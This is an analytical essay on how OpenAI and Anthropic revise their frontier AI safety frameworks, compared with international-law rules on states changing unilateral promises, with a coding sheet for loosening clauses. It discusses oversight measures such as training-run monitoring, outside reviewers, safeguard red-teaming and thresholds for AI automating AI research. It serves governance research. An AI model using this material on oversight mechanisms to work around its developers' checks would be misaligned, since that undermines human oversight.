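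In Section 4.4 of the existing text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, the company decided that Astra had reached that level. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that decision, still linked to the April 2025 version, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement since. The update was supposed to come first, but this was not a breach, because OpenAI had written "we expect to", which is weaker than "we will".

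OpenAI has become stricter in ways that its framework does not show. Constantin reports that the company paused training for about two weeks and made new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% more computing, mandatory for its most capable training runs.

Google DeepMind's approach to rivals is looser than OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause names a triggering event and lists what the company must do before relying on the clause.

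### What Anthropic gave up in version 3.0

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 2.0 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. These commitments applied whether or not other developers did the same.

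Version 3.0 removed them as unconditional commitments. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. The two differ greatly for AI that can automate AI research. The industry recommendation is for a developer to make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not use stolen models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan commits it to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and the use of AI to search those logs for threats, among other measures, but not to achieving that level of security.

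Some firm commitments remain. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It may change the specific measures if the replacements are at least as robust.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day, saying that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but with evidence this unclear, its case was weak.

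It also said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were more interested in competitiveness, and that some of the safeguards it would need for later models might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND, a research organization, had concluded that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

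Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favor, because a quiet redefinition would have attracted much less criticism than an open retreat.

Some of these reasons are better grounds than others for dropping a commitment to pause. Ambiguous tests had not made the old policy unworkable, since Anthropic had responded by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It is a stronger reason that some later safeguards were impossible, but this shows only that the company might have had to pause, which is what the commitment was for. Anthropic's case therefore depends mostly on a further argument, that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development,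 and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

That argument may be right, but it would fail if a pause by a leading company led governments to act or slowed its competitors, and nobody has seen a leading company try one. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment because of a forecast, before it had to choose between keeping the commitment and keeping up with competitors.

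### What replaced the commitments

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. These are "not hard commitments", and the company can change them, but it says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it (§2). To discourage this, it records every change and keeps the old wording. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the goal as set in February, with a target date of 1 January 2027, and records that the company met it on 6 October 2026.

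The other main addition is the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research) and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the conclusions (§3.6). The trust can also request a review. Readers now get far more information about Anthropic's reasoning than under the first policy, but fewer of the company's conclusions oblige it to stop.

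### Could the company always have done this?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The company had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Karnofsky conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it could not later undo.

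The older text supports him. A footnote in version 2 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The commitments were therefore not strictly unconditional, but the exception covered only that situation, and Anthropic had not announced that it had arisen when version 3.0 came out.

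Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that the change damaged trust. Karnofsky is right about what the policy allowed, but that does not answer the objection, since the commitment was useful largely because people expected Anthropic not to use its right to amend it. Anthropic had hoped that the policy would force its own staff to build safeguards in time and encourage other companies to follow. Both effects are weaker if people expect the company to revise a requirement before it becomes burdensome. Employees, customers and officials who relied on the old commitment also have reason to trust the new ones less.

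### The appendix on competitors

Appendix A of the current policy contains commitments that depend on what other companies do. Two of them can require Anthropic to delay development and deployment.

| Could a rival soon have a highly capable model? | Do all such rivals have strong safeguards? | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| No, on clear evidence | Not relevant | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
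| Yes | Yes, on strong evidence | Delay as needed until its safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| Yes | No, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic rewrote its policy because it was worried about the situation in the bottom row. This situation is also the most likely one when several companies are closely matched and reveal little about their security. A single rival with poor safeguards, or with safeguards Anthropic cannot assess, puts Anthropic in this row, however careful the others are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

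If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because other models pose the same risks, and the overall risk is high, it must still compare its safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation (§3.3). If the risks from other models are a major reason for the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report. Under a third commitment in Appendix A, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay anything.

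Anthropic can also pause when Appendix A does not require it to, and version 3.1 made this explicit. In November 2026 its chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He described Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hoped "to formalize over time". The delay is evidence that the company will sometimes slow down without being obliged to, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy and cannot rely on the company to do it again.

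### Four more versions

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in its first 134 days, on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. In the 29 months before version 3.0, the company had issued only three new versions. The last amendment, version 3.4, was still current in mid-November.

The amendments strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, but it also entitles fewer employees to the complete version, which must now go to at least 200 people rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The policy's change log lists each change, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes since the previous report.

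The most consequential edits concern the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic redefined in versions 3.1 and 3.4. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, two years' progress happens in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

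Version 3.4 specified that Anthropic does not count the threshold as met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown. Suppose that progress would have fallen to threefold a year without the tools but stays at ninefold with them. The tools have doubled the speed, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue at the same pace rather than accelerate.

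That is a defensible choice about what to measure, but Anthropic was close enough to the threshold that a small change in the definition could decide whether a safeguard applied. In its August report, the company estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

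In November Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. This leaves some doubt about whether the commitments in Appendix A apply yet, since they take effect once Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications".

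In an earlier edit, Anthropic narrowed a security requirement just before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it changed a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It first applied the standard's safeguards to a model that same month. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the risks in question came mainly from large numbers of users.

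### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

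The Act thus makes a framework's requirements enforceable until the developer changes them, and it does not require the developer to wait before doing so. A company that expects to miss one of its own requirements can amend the requirement first. It then has to publish an explanation within 30 days after the change, but does not owe California a penalty.

The Act also applies to the document that a company designates as its legal framework, which may not be its best-known one. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic meets its legal requirements through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A developer might therefore weaken its voluntary framework without having to justify the change under the Act, as long as the legal document stays the same. Anthropic explained version 3.0 of the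 Responsible Scaling Policy at length on the day it took effect, so the gap made no practical difference in that case.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets more rules on amendment. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, record how and why they changed them, and send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They must also keep their frameworks at least "state of the art". Only this last rule limits what a new version may contain, because a developer that fell well behind its peers would have trouble meeting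 it. But the standard might fall if the whole industry relaxed its safeguards. Under the AI Act as adopted, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies also promised governments that they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This pledge resembles the commitment that Anthropic dropped two years later. It is voluntary and lets each company set its own thresholds, so a company can relax a threshold and still claim to honor the pledge.

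The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed with President Trump in September 2026, is also voluntary. Amodei notes that it encourages companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors could make unannounced exceptions harder to hide, but would not prevent a company from changing the rules they audit.

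Anthropic disclosed that it had met its research threshold by amending its prospectus, the document that securities law requires a company to file before it sells shares to the public. An earlier version had warned investors only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was from August.

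## When may a state change a promise it made alone?

States also make promises alone, as AI developers do in their safety frameworks. International law can still stop a state from taking such a promise back. How far it restricts the state depends on whether the promise is a public declaration, an acceptance of an international court's jurisdiction, or a national climate pledge.

### A promise made in public

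In May 1973 Australia sued France at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France did not appear, but during 1974 its officials began to announce that the tests would stop. In a June note to New Zealand, which had brought a parallel case, France qualified this by promising that the coming tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". In July the French president told a press conference that he had made it clear this round would be the last. In October the defense minister stated twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975 and agreed, when someone raised it, that he had left out that qualification.

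In *Nuclear Tests*, the International Court of Justice (1974) held that these statements, taken together, bound France. A state binds itself if it makes a promise publicly and intends to be bound. Nobody has to accept the promise, give anything in return or reply. Australia's attorney-general had told the Senate that the French statements gave his country no legal protection, but the Court was free to read them differently. France had always denied any legal duty to stop testing, but that did not matter either. The Court found, by nine votes to six, that Australia had obtained what it wanted and there was nothing left to decide.

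The French statements did not mention any right to reconsider, and the Court held that France had not implicitly kept "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". If the basis of the judgment changed, Australia could ask the Court to re-examine the situation. France's earlier denunciation of a treaty on which Australia relied for the Court's jurisdiction would not by itself block such a request.

Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues denied in *Joint Dissenting Opinion* that Australia's claim had lost its purpose. An early commentary, *Word Made Law*, observed that the Court had avoided deciding whether the tests were illegal, and that France might well have ignored a ruling against it. The Court's finding that France intended to be bound is also open to doubt. The Court called for a narrow reading of statements that limit a state's freedom, then found a binding promise in remarks to journalists. It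 had a practical reason to find one, because the promise let it close an awkward case.

The International Law Commission (2006), which had also drafted the Vienna Convention, later built ten Guiding Principles on this judgment. A declaration creates obligations only if it is clear and specific and comes from someone with authority to bind the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority by virtue of their office. Under Principle 10, a state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on:

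- any terms in the declaration about revoking it
- how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it
- how far circumstances have fundamentally changed

The Commission left this list open-ended and stressed that a state may still amend or end its promise for good reason. Reliance counts when another state has changed its position to its own disadvantage because of the promise. The last factor follows the Vienna Convention's strict rule on changed circumstances, which Ukraine would have to satisfy to justify suspending the Mine Ban Convention.

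Suppose a government publicly promises not to dam a shared river for 20 years, then wants to start building after five. If the declaration says it lapses during a severe power shortage, and one occurs, the government could probably go ahead. If the declaration has no such term, and a downstream neighbor has built irrigation canals that the dam would leave dry, revoking the promise looks arbitrary. A new government's preference for hydropower would hardly count as a fundamental change of circumstances.

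The Principles don't weight these factors or set a notice period, which makes the freedom to revoke hard to code. A coder can find the declaration's own terms in its text, but reliance depends on what other states do afterwards. A declaration may therefore be easy to revoke in its first year and very hard to revoke in its tenth, even if its text stays the same.

A government can avoid the problem by promising less clearly. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, made statements to the Conference on Disarmament. States without nuclear weapons doubted that the statements were binding, and the Commission thought the wording justified their doubts. If a government has promised clearly, even its own domestic law may do little to release it. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister wrote a note acknowledging Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes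 archipelago. Colombian law later nullified the note because he had lacked the authority to write it, but Colombia has not challenged the commitment internationally.

### Accepting the Court's jurisdiction

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented. Under the "optional clause" of the Court's Statute, a state may consent in advance by making a declaration that covers disputes with any other state "accepting the same obligation". Each state writes its own terms and may exclude some kinds of dispute, set an end date, and choose how much notice, if any, it must give to withdraw.

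Some of these exclusions are self-judging. The United States' 1946 declaration excluded matters essentially within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America". That wording let the government keep a case from the Court without amending the declaration. Another American exclusion covered disputes under a multilateral treaty unless all the parties "affected by the decision" were before the Court. It did not specify who decides which states are affected, and the Court held that it had to decide this itself.

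Some states also reserve a right to amend their declarations with immediate effect. A government that expects a lawsuit can then exclude the dispute immediately, if it acts before the other state files. The United States had not reserved a right to amend. Its declaration was to run for five years and then remain in force until six months after the government gave notice of termination.

On 6 April 1984, Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN that the United States' declaration would no longer apply to disputes with any Central American state or arising from events in Central America, effective immediately and for two years. Three days later, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over military and paramilitary activities in Nicaragua and the waters off its coasts (*Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, 1984). An immediate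 change would have prevented the Court from hearing the case under the optional clause. If the change required six months' notice, it would not take effect until 6 October, and a change that takes effect after a case begins does not remove the Court's jurisdiction.

The United States first argued that the six-month notice clause applied only to termination, whereas the letter merely modified the declaration. The Court thought this distinction made no difference, because the letter was meant to achieve "a partial and temporary termination" and the clause covered both kinds of change.

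The United States also claimed that every state has an inherent right to modify its acceptance, and that practice had changed since 1946. The Court agreed that a state keeps the power to modify or end a unilateral act. But declarations under the optional clause also create two-sided commitments among the states that make them, and the United States had freely chosen to promise those states that any change would wait six months.

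The United States also argued from reciprocity. Nicaragua's 1929 declaration had no time limit, so the United States inferred that Nicaragua could end it without notice. On that view, Nicaragua had not accepted "the same obligation" and could not hold the United States to six months' notice. The Court answered that reciprocity concerns which disputes states have agreed to submit, not the formal conditions for ending their consent. It also doubted that Nicaragua could end its declaration without notice. By analogy with treaty law, a state that has set no time limit must still give reasonable notice, and three days was not reasonable.

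That last point gives a rule for declarations that do not mention notice. The table applies the Court's reasoning to different clauses, assuming a state excludes a dispute on 6 April and its opponent files on 9 April.

| What the declaration provides | When the change takes effect | Can the case go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| A right to amend with immediate effect | 6 April | No |
| Six months' notice | 6 October | Yes |
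| Nothing about notice | After a reasonable time | Yes |

A state that promises less keeps more freedom to change its promise, which could discourage governments from offering notice at all. But a notice period reassures other states only if the state that offered it cannot drop it when a lawsuit is coming. The Court relied on good faith, as it had in *Nuclear Tests*, which it quoted at length.

The Court was more lenient with Nicaragua, which had never completed the ratification that its 1929 declaration needed. Nicaragua promised the ratification document in a 1939 telegram, but the document seems never to have arrived. The Court still treated Nicaragua as bound, because official publications had listed it for decades as having accepted the Court's jurisdiction and Nicaragua had not objected. Both states' commitments therefore depended partly on what others could reasonably believe.

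### Raising or lowering a climate pledge

Under the Paris Agreement, each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a climate pledge, formally called a nationally determined contribution, and submit a new one every five years. Article 4.11 allows a party to adjust its existing pledge "at any time" with a view to "enhancing its level of ambition". The party needs no approval and does not have to give notice. The article mentions only stronger pledges, and lawyers disagree about whether a party may also weaken one.

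C2ES's *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017) argued that a state may lower its climate pledge on its own. The American government was then debating its participation in the Agreement and its pledge to cut emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. By the brief's reading, Article 4.11 encourages states to strengthen their pledges but doesn't forbid other changes, and the duty to "maintain" pledges requires a state to always have a pledge, not to keep the same one. Susan Biniaz and Daniel Bodansky, both experienced climate lawyers, contributed to the brief. It reports that negotiators considered and rejected a ban on lowering pledges. Some feared that a ban would lead states to pledge less at the start, and some preferred that a state adjust its pledge rather than leave the Agreement, much as trade negotiators prefer that a state use an escape clause rather than breach a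 treaty.

Church, a lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth, called this the "permissive interpretation" in *Can the US legally weaken its Paris Agreement climate pledge*. He suspected that the American government wanted to learn how little it could do without facing the diplomatic consequences of withdrawal. He said the Agreement was designed to let political commitment rise and fall while ambition kept increasing.

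More recently, Shmakova (2026), in *States’ Obligations in Relation to Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement*, concluded that the Agreement "generally prohibits" states from setting lower targets than in their previous pledges. She also cites the negotiating history, but her conclusion is about a state's next pledge, while C2ES was writing about changes to a pledge already in force. Article 4.3 provides that each successive pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition".

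In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. It read "will" in Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement as prescriptive, so pledges must become more demanding over time. A state must also do its utmost to make each pledge reflect its highest possible ambition. The Court discussed these duties only for successive pledges and did not mention Article 4.11 in that discussion, so it did not directly settle whether a state may lower an existing pledge.

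The opinion still makes the permissive interpretation harder to defend. Suppose a state pledges a 40% cut by 2030, lowers that pledge to 30% in 2028, and then pledges 35% by 2035. The new pledge goes beyond the 30% then in force but is weaker than the original 40%. If states could freely revise downward, they could avoid the duty of progression this way. The Court's standard of highest possible ambition would probably prohibit this, unless the state could show that its circumstances had become much worse.

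Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, disputes the Court's reading of "will" in Article 4.3, which she thinks expresses a strong expectation but not an obligation. Eleven of the nineteen provisions in Article 4 use "shall" to impose a duty, and the article's other uses of "will" are predictions. Her criticism carries some weight because she was counsel for Vanuatu in the proceedings, and Vanuatu supported the opinion. She still defends the Court's broader conclusion that the Agreement sets standards for what pledges contain.

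Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* notes that the Court's opinion is not legally binding. Governments have responded to it in different ways. Rajamani reports that the decisions of the November 2025 climate conference in Belém do not mention it. But according to Shmakova, the UN General Assembly later adopted a resolution supporting it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions.

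Because a state chooses how to measure its own progress, it may be able to weaken its pledge without openly lowering it. *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet* argues that this freedom allows successive pledges to loosen the actual limit on emissions. Its example is India, whose 2035 pledge raises all three numerical targets from their 2030 levels and so meets the wording of Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement.

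For example, suppose a country's output and emissions both start at 100. It pledges to cut emissions per unit of output to 45% below the starting level by 2030, then to 50% below it by 2035. If output reaches 300 in 2030, the country may emit 165. If output reaches 400 in 2035, it may emit 200. The second pledge is stricter by the country's own measure but allows more emissions in total. A coder would have to choose a measure before deciding whether the pledge had become stronger or weaker.

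The rule against arbitrary revocation, Principle 10 of the International Law Commission's Principles, does not appear to cover climate pledges directly. Minnerop, in *Nationally Determined Contributions Post-Global Stocktake*, classes these pledges as unilateral acts that a treaty prescribes. The Commission limited its Principles to declarations that states make in the free exercise of their powers, and left out acts that international law expressly authorizes. A lawyer could still apply Principle 10 by analogy, but would have to show that the pledge was clear, that the state meant it to be binding in itself, and that others had relied on it.

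### Who can object to a change?

A state can change all three instruments without anyone else's vote, but the limits on such changes, and who can enforce those limits, differ a great deal.

| Question | Public declaration | Acceptance of jurisdiction | Climate pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may change it? | The state that made it | The state that made it | The state that made it |
| In which direction? | Either, but it may not revoke arbitrarily | Either, within the declaration's own terms | Upward; lawyers dispute downward changes |
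| With what notice? | No fixed period | The stated period, or a reasonable time if none is stated | None |
| Who may object? | States to which it owes the promise | A state that has accepted the same obligation and sues | Other states; some national courts |

An objection is most useful when a court can act on it. Nicaragua could sue because both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and the notice clause kept the American acceptance in force long enough for Nicaragua to file. A state that has relied on another state's public declaration may have a good claim but no court to hear it, unless the declaring state has separately consented to a court's jurisdiction.

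No body under the Paris Agreement may judge whether an individual pledge is good enough. Rajamani explains that the rules forbid expert reviewers from assessing a pledge's adequacy, and that the global stocktake, held every five years, measures only collective progress. The compliance committee can act when a party fails to submit a pledge, and by April 2025 it had opened proceedings against 171 parties over this duty. It may not examine what a pledge contains, so a state that lowered its target would attract less attention from the committee than a state that submitted an ambitious target late.

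Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports the Court's finding that states owe their duties to protect the climate to the international community as a whole. This strengthens any state's position if it objects, even if it cannot show special damage. National courts can go further because they have power over their own governments. In January 2026 the Hague District Court ruled that the Netherlands' climate policy was unlawful because it did not contribute equitably to limiting warming to 1.5°C. Rajamani notes that the judges cited the advisory opinion when they chose that standard.

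## Which treaty categories fit a framework its author can change at will?

Most treaty categories assume at least two parties to a shared text, but a developer's framework has only one author. OpenAI and Anthropic each call their framework a "living document", and each can rewrite it without outside consent. The table lists eight treaty categories, the condition that defines each one, and the framework clause closest to it.

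| Treaty category | Defining condition | Closest clause or event | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | A party suspends some obligations for a time, under stated conditions | OpenAI's competitor clause (§4.3) | Mostly, but it has no time limit |
| Derogation | An emergency permits suspension, but some obligations survive any emergency | The "extreme emergency" exception in Anthropic's first policy | Partly, because it protected no core |
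| Reservation | A state joins a shared text but excludes part of it for itself | A company's signature on part of a common code | Not for a company's own framework |
| Review date | The parties must re-examine the terms by a set date | OpenAI's yearly reviews | Yes |
| Amendment | The parties change a text that otherwise continues | Anthropic's rule on policy changes (§4, item 8) | In name, but no other party consents |
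| Renegotiation | The parties bargain over new terms | None | No |
| Withdrawal | A party ends all its obligations | None, though an amendment can have the same effect | No |
| Self-judging clause | The party that invokes the clause decides whether its conditions are met | Nearly every condition in both frameworks | Yes, but it separates few clauses |

### Exceptions for emergencies and rivals

OpenAI's competitor clause meets most of the definition of an escape clause. It covers only some obligations, because the company may adjust its safeguards "in that capability area". It states its conditions, and the rest of the framework continues to apply. But it has no time limit, so OpenAI does not have to restore its old safeguards when the rival improves, whereas a country that used the trade safeguard clause got temporary relief.

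The requirement to stay more protective than the rival partly makes up for this. Suppose again that safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10. OpenAI starts at 8, a rival releases a dangerous model at 1, and OpenAI drops to 4. If the rival later improves to 5, OpenAI has to go above 5, at least if the duty to "keep" its safeguards higher is continuing. OpenAI could then stay at 6 permanently, without returning to 8.

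OpenAI also judges these conditions itself, so the clause is close to a self-judging escape clause, but the code "self-judging" is less informative here than it is for treaties. When an American exclusion did not specify who would decide which states a ruling affected, the International Court of Justice ruled that the court itself would. No court does this for a voluntary framework, so the company judges any condition that has no named judge, and a coder would enter "self-judging" almost everywhere.

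The few exceptions are worth recording, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to withhold approval from some Risk Reports (§3.4, item 5). Anthropic also asks outside reviewers to publish their disagreements with its Risk Reports, but the reviewers cannot block a decision and may be unable to share what they know. Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions kept the evaluator METR from passing on forecasts about future models, and Anthropic later relied on its own expectations for such models when it decided it had met its research threshold.

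Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained something closer to a derogation. According to GovAI, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was an imminent global catastrophe caused by a bad actor's reckless AI development, which AI could help defend against. That standard is about as demanding as the test in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires a threat to "the life of the nation".

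The Covenant also lists seven rights that states cannot suspend even in an emergency. Anthropic's exception had no equivalent list of safeguards. The current policy promises to maintain or improve existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do, which might count as such a safeguard, but the board could amend that promise too. OpenAI's competitor clause sets no fixed minimum either, because the minimum depends on the rival's safeguards.

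When a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI can ask its Safety Advisory Group for an urgent review (Appendix B). This emergency procedure is meant to help the company contain the risk faster, whereas a government derogates in an emergency to loosen its obligations.

### Joining part of a shared text

A reservation exempts a party from part of a text that others have also accepted, so a company that leaves a risk out of its own framework is not making one. Anthropic's statement that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own resembles a reservation, but Anthropic wrote those recommendations itself and they are not a common rule.

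Reservations become possible once several companies sign the same document. In 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Like a reservation, this put xAI on different terms from the other signatories.

Unlike a reservation, however, it removed no duty. The EU's AI Act still required xAI to meet its transparency and copyright rules, so the company had only given up one way of showing compliance. Other signatories had no right to object and gained no matching freedom in their dealings with xAI.

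Coders should therefore ask about reservations for common codes and pledges, but enter "not applicable" for a company's own framework. Entering "no reservations" could mislead readers into thinking the framework is strict.

### Reviewing, rewriting and leaving

The review-date category applies easily to safety frameworks because a company can review its own text without a partner. A coder should distinguish reviewing the text from checking whether the company followed it. Anthropic sets no date for reviewing its policy, but about once a year it commissions a third party to check whether it met its main procedural commitments (§4, item 7). That check doesn't assess whether the models are safe.

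The Preparedness Framework has the opposite arrangement. OpenAI must review the text every year, and §5, on accountability, provides for outside tests of models and safeguards, but not for an outside check on whether the company followed the framework. A single code for "has a review" would not distinguish the two arrangements.

Outsiders may not know whether a review has taken place, because Appendix B does not require OpenAI to publish the result. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework 16 months after publishing the current version, but it may have reviewed the text in between and decided to change nothing, which would satisfy the rule.

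Amendment is harder to classify. When Anthropic changes its policy, it amends it in the ordinary sense, because the text changes and the policy continues. But treaty law makes amendment difficult by requiring other parties to agree and letting those that refuse keep the old text, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can withhold agreement to a change or keep the old policy in force for themselves.

The trust comes closest, because it has a right to be consulted. Giving it a veto might not settle the matter, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the employees' support.

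A general power to amend therefore matches none of the treaty categories. The closest legal parallel is a state's acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction where the state has reserved the right to change that acceptance with immediate effect. A coder should give the power its own category, because coding it as "amendment" would suggest that someone else has to agree.

Renegotiation has no equivalent in a framework that its author can change alone. Governments reopened investment treaties after learning from arbitration claims what the terms required, and Anthropic described similar learning when it said that years of ambiguous test results had contributed to version 3.0 of its framework. But the governments needed their treaty partners to agree to new terms.

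Neither company's framework has a withdrawal clause, and neither needs one, because each company can end an obligation by amending its framework without abandoning it. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that its models could manipulate people's opinions, as a category in the Preparedness Framework. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions, and that it would continue to restrict political manipulation through its other policies. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that testing for such risks had gone from mandatory to voluntary.

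Anthropic did something similar in version 3.0. GovAI notes that the new policy removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. These changes resemble a state's withdrawal from part of a treaty, which is normally allowed only if the treaty provides for it or the other parties agree.

A count of frameworks would miss such changes because the document survives them. GovAI reports that 11 companies have followed Anthropic in adopting a framework. If all 12 deleted their strictest requirement, the count would still be 12, whereas each state that left a treaty would notify its depositary.

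### A coding sheet

Since the treaty labels fit unevenly, a coder will learn more by recording the features behind them. The table lists nine questions that apply to any clause or decision that loosens a framework. Possible answers are in brackets, and "silent" is also an option for every question. The table shows the codes for OpenAI's competitor clause, Anthropic's general amendment clause and the change Anthropic made in version 3.0.

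| Question | Competitor clause (OpenAI, §4.3) | Amendment clause (Anthropic, §4, item 8) | Change to version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act? (executives, board, outsider) | Executives; the board can reverse them | Board, on a proposal from executives | Board |
| What is the trigger? (none, stated event) | A rival's dangerous system without comparable safeguards | None | None required |
| Who judges the trigger? (company, outsider, not applicable) | Company | Not applicable | Not applicable |
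| Whose approval is needed? (internal, outsider consulted, outsider consents) | Internal | Outsider consulted | Outsider consulted |
| How much notice? (number of days) | Silent | 0 days allowed | 0 days |
| Is there a time limit? (none, date, end of trigger) | None | None | None |
| What is the price? (none, chosen by the company, set by others) | None | None | Chosen by the company: new reports and goals |
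| What must or did the company disclose? (nothing, the fact, the text, reasons) | The fact, and information comparing its safeguards with the rival's | The new text and a record of the differences | The text and detailed reasons |
| What remains afterwards? (fixed minimum, moving minimum, no minimum) | Moving minimum, just above the rival's safeguards | No minimum | Weapons protections, reporting duties and conditional delays |

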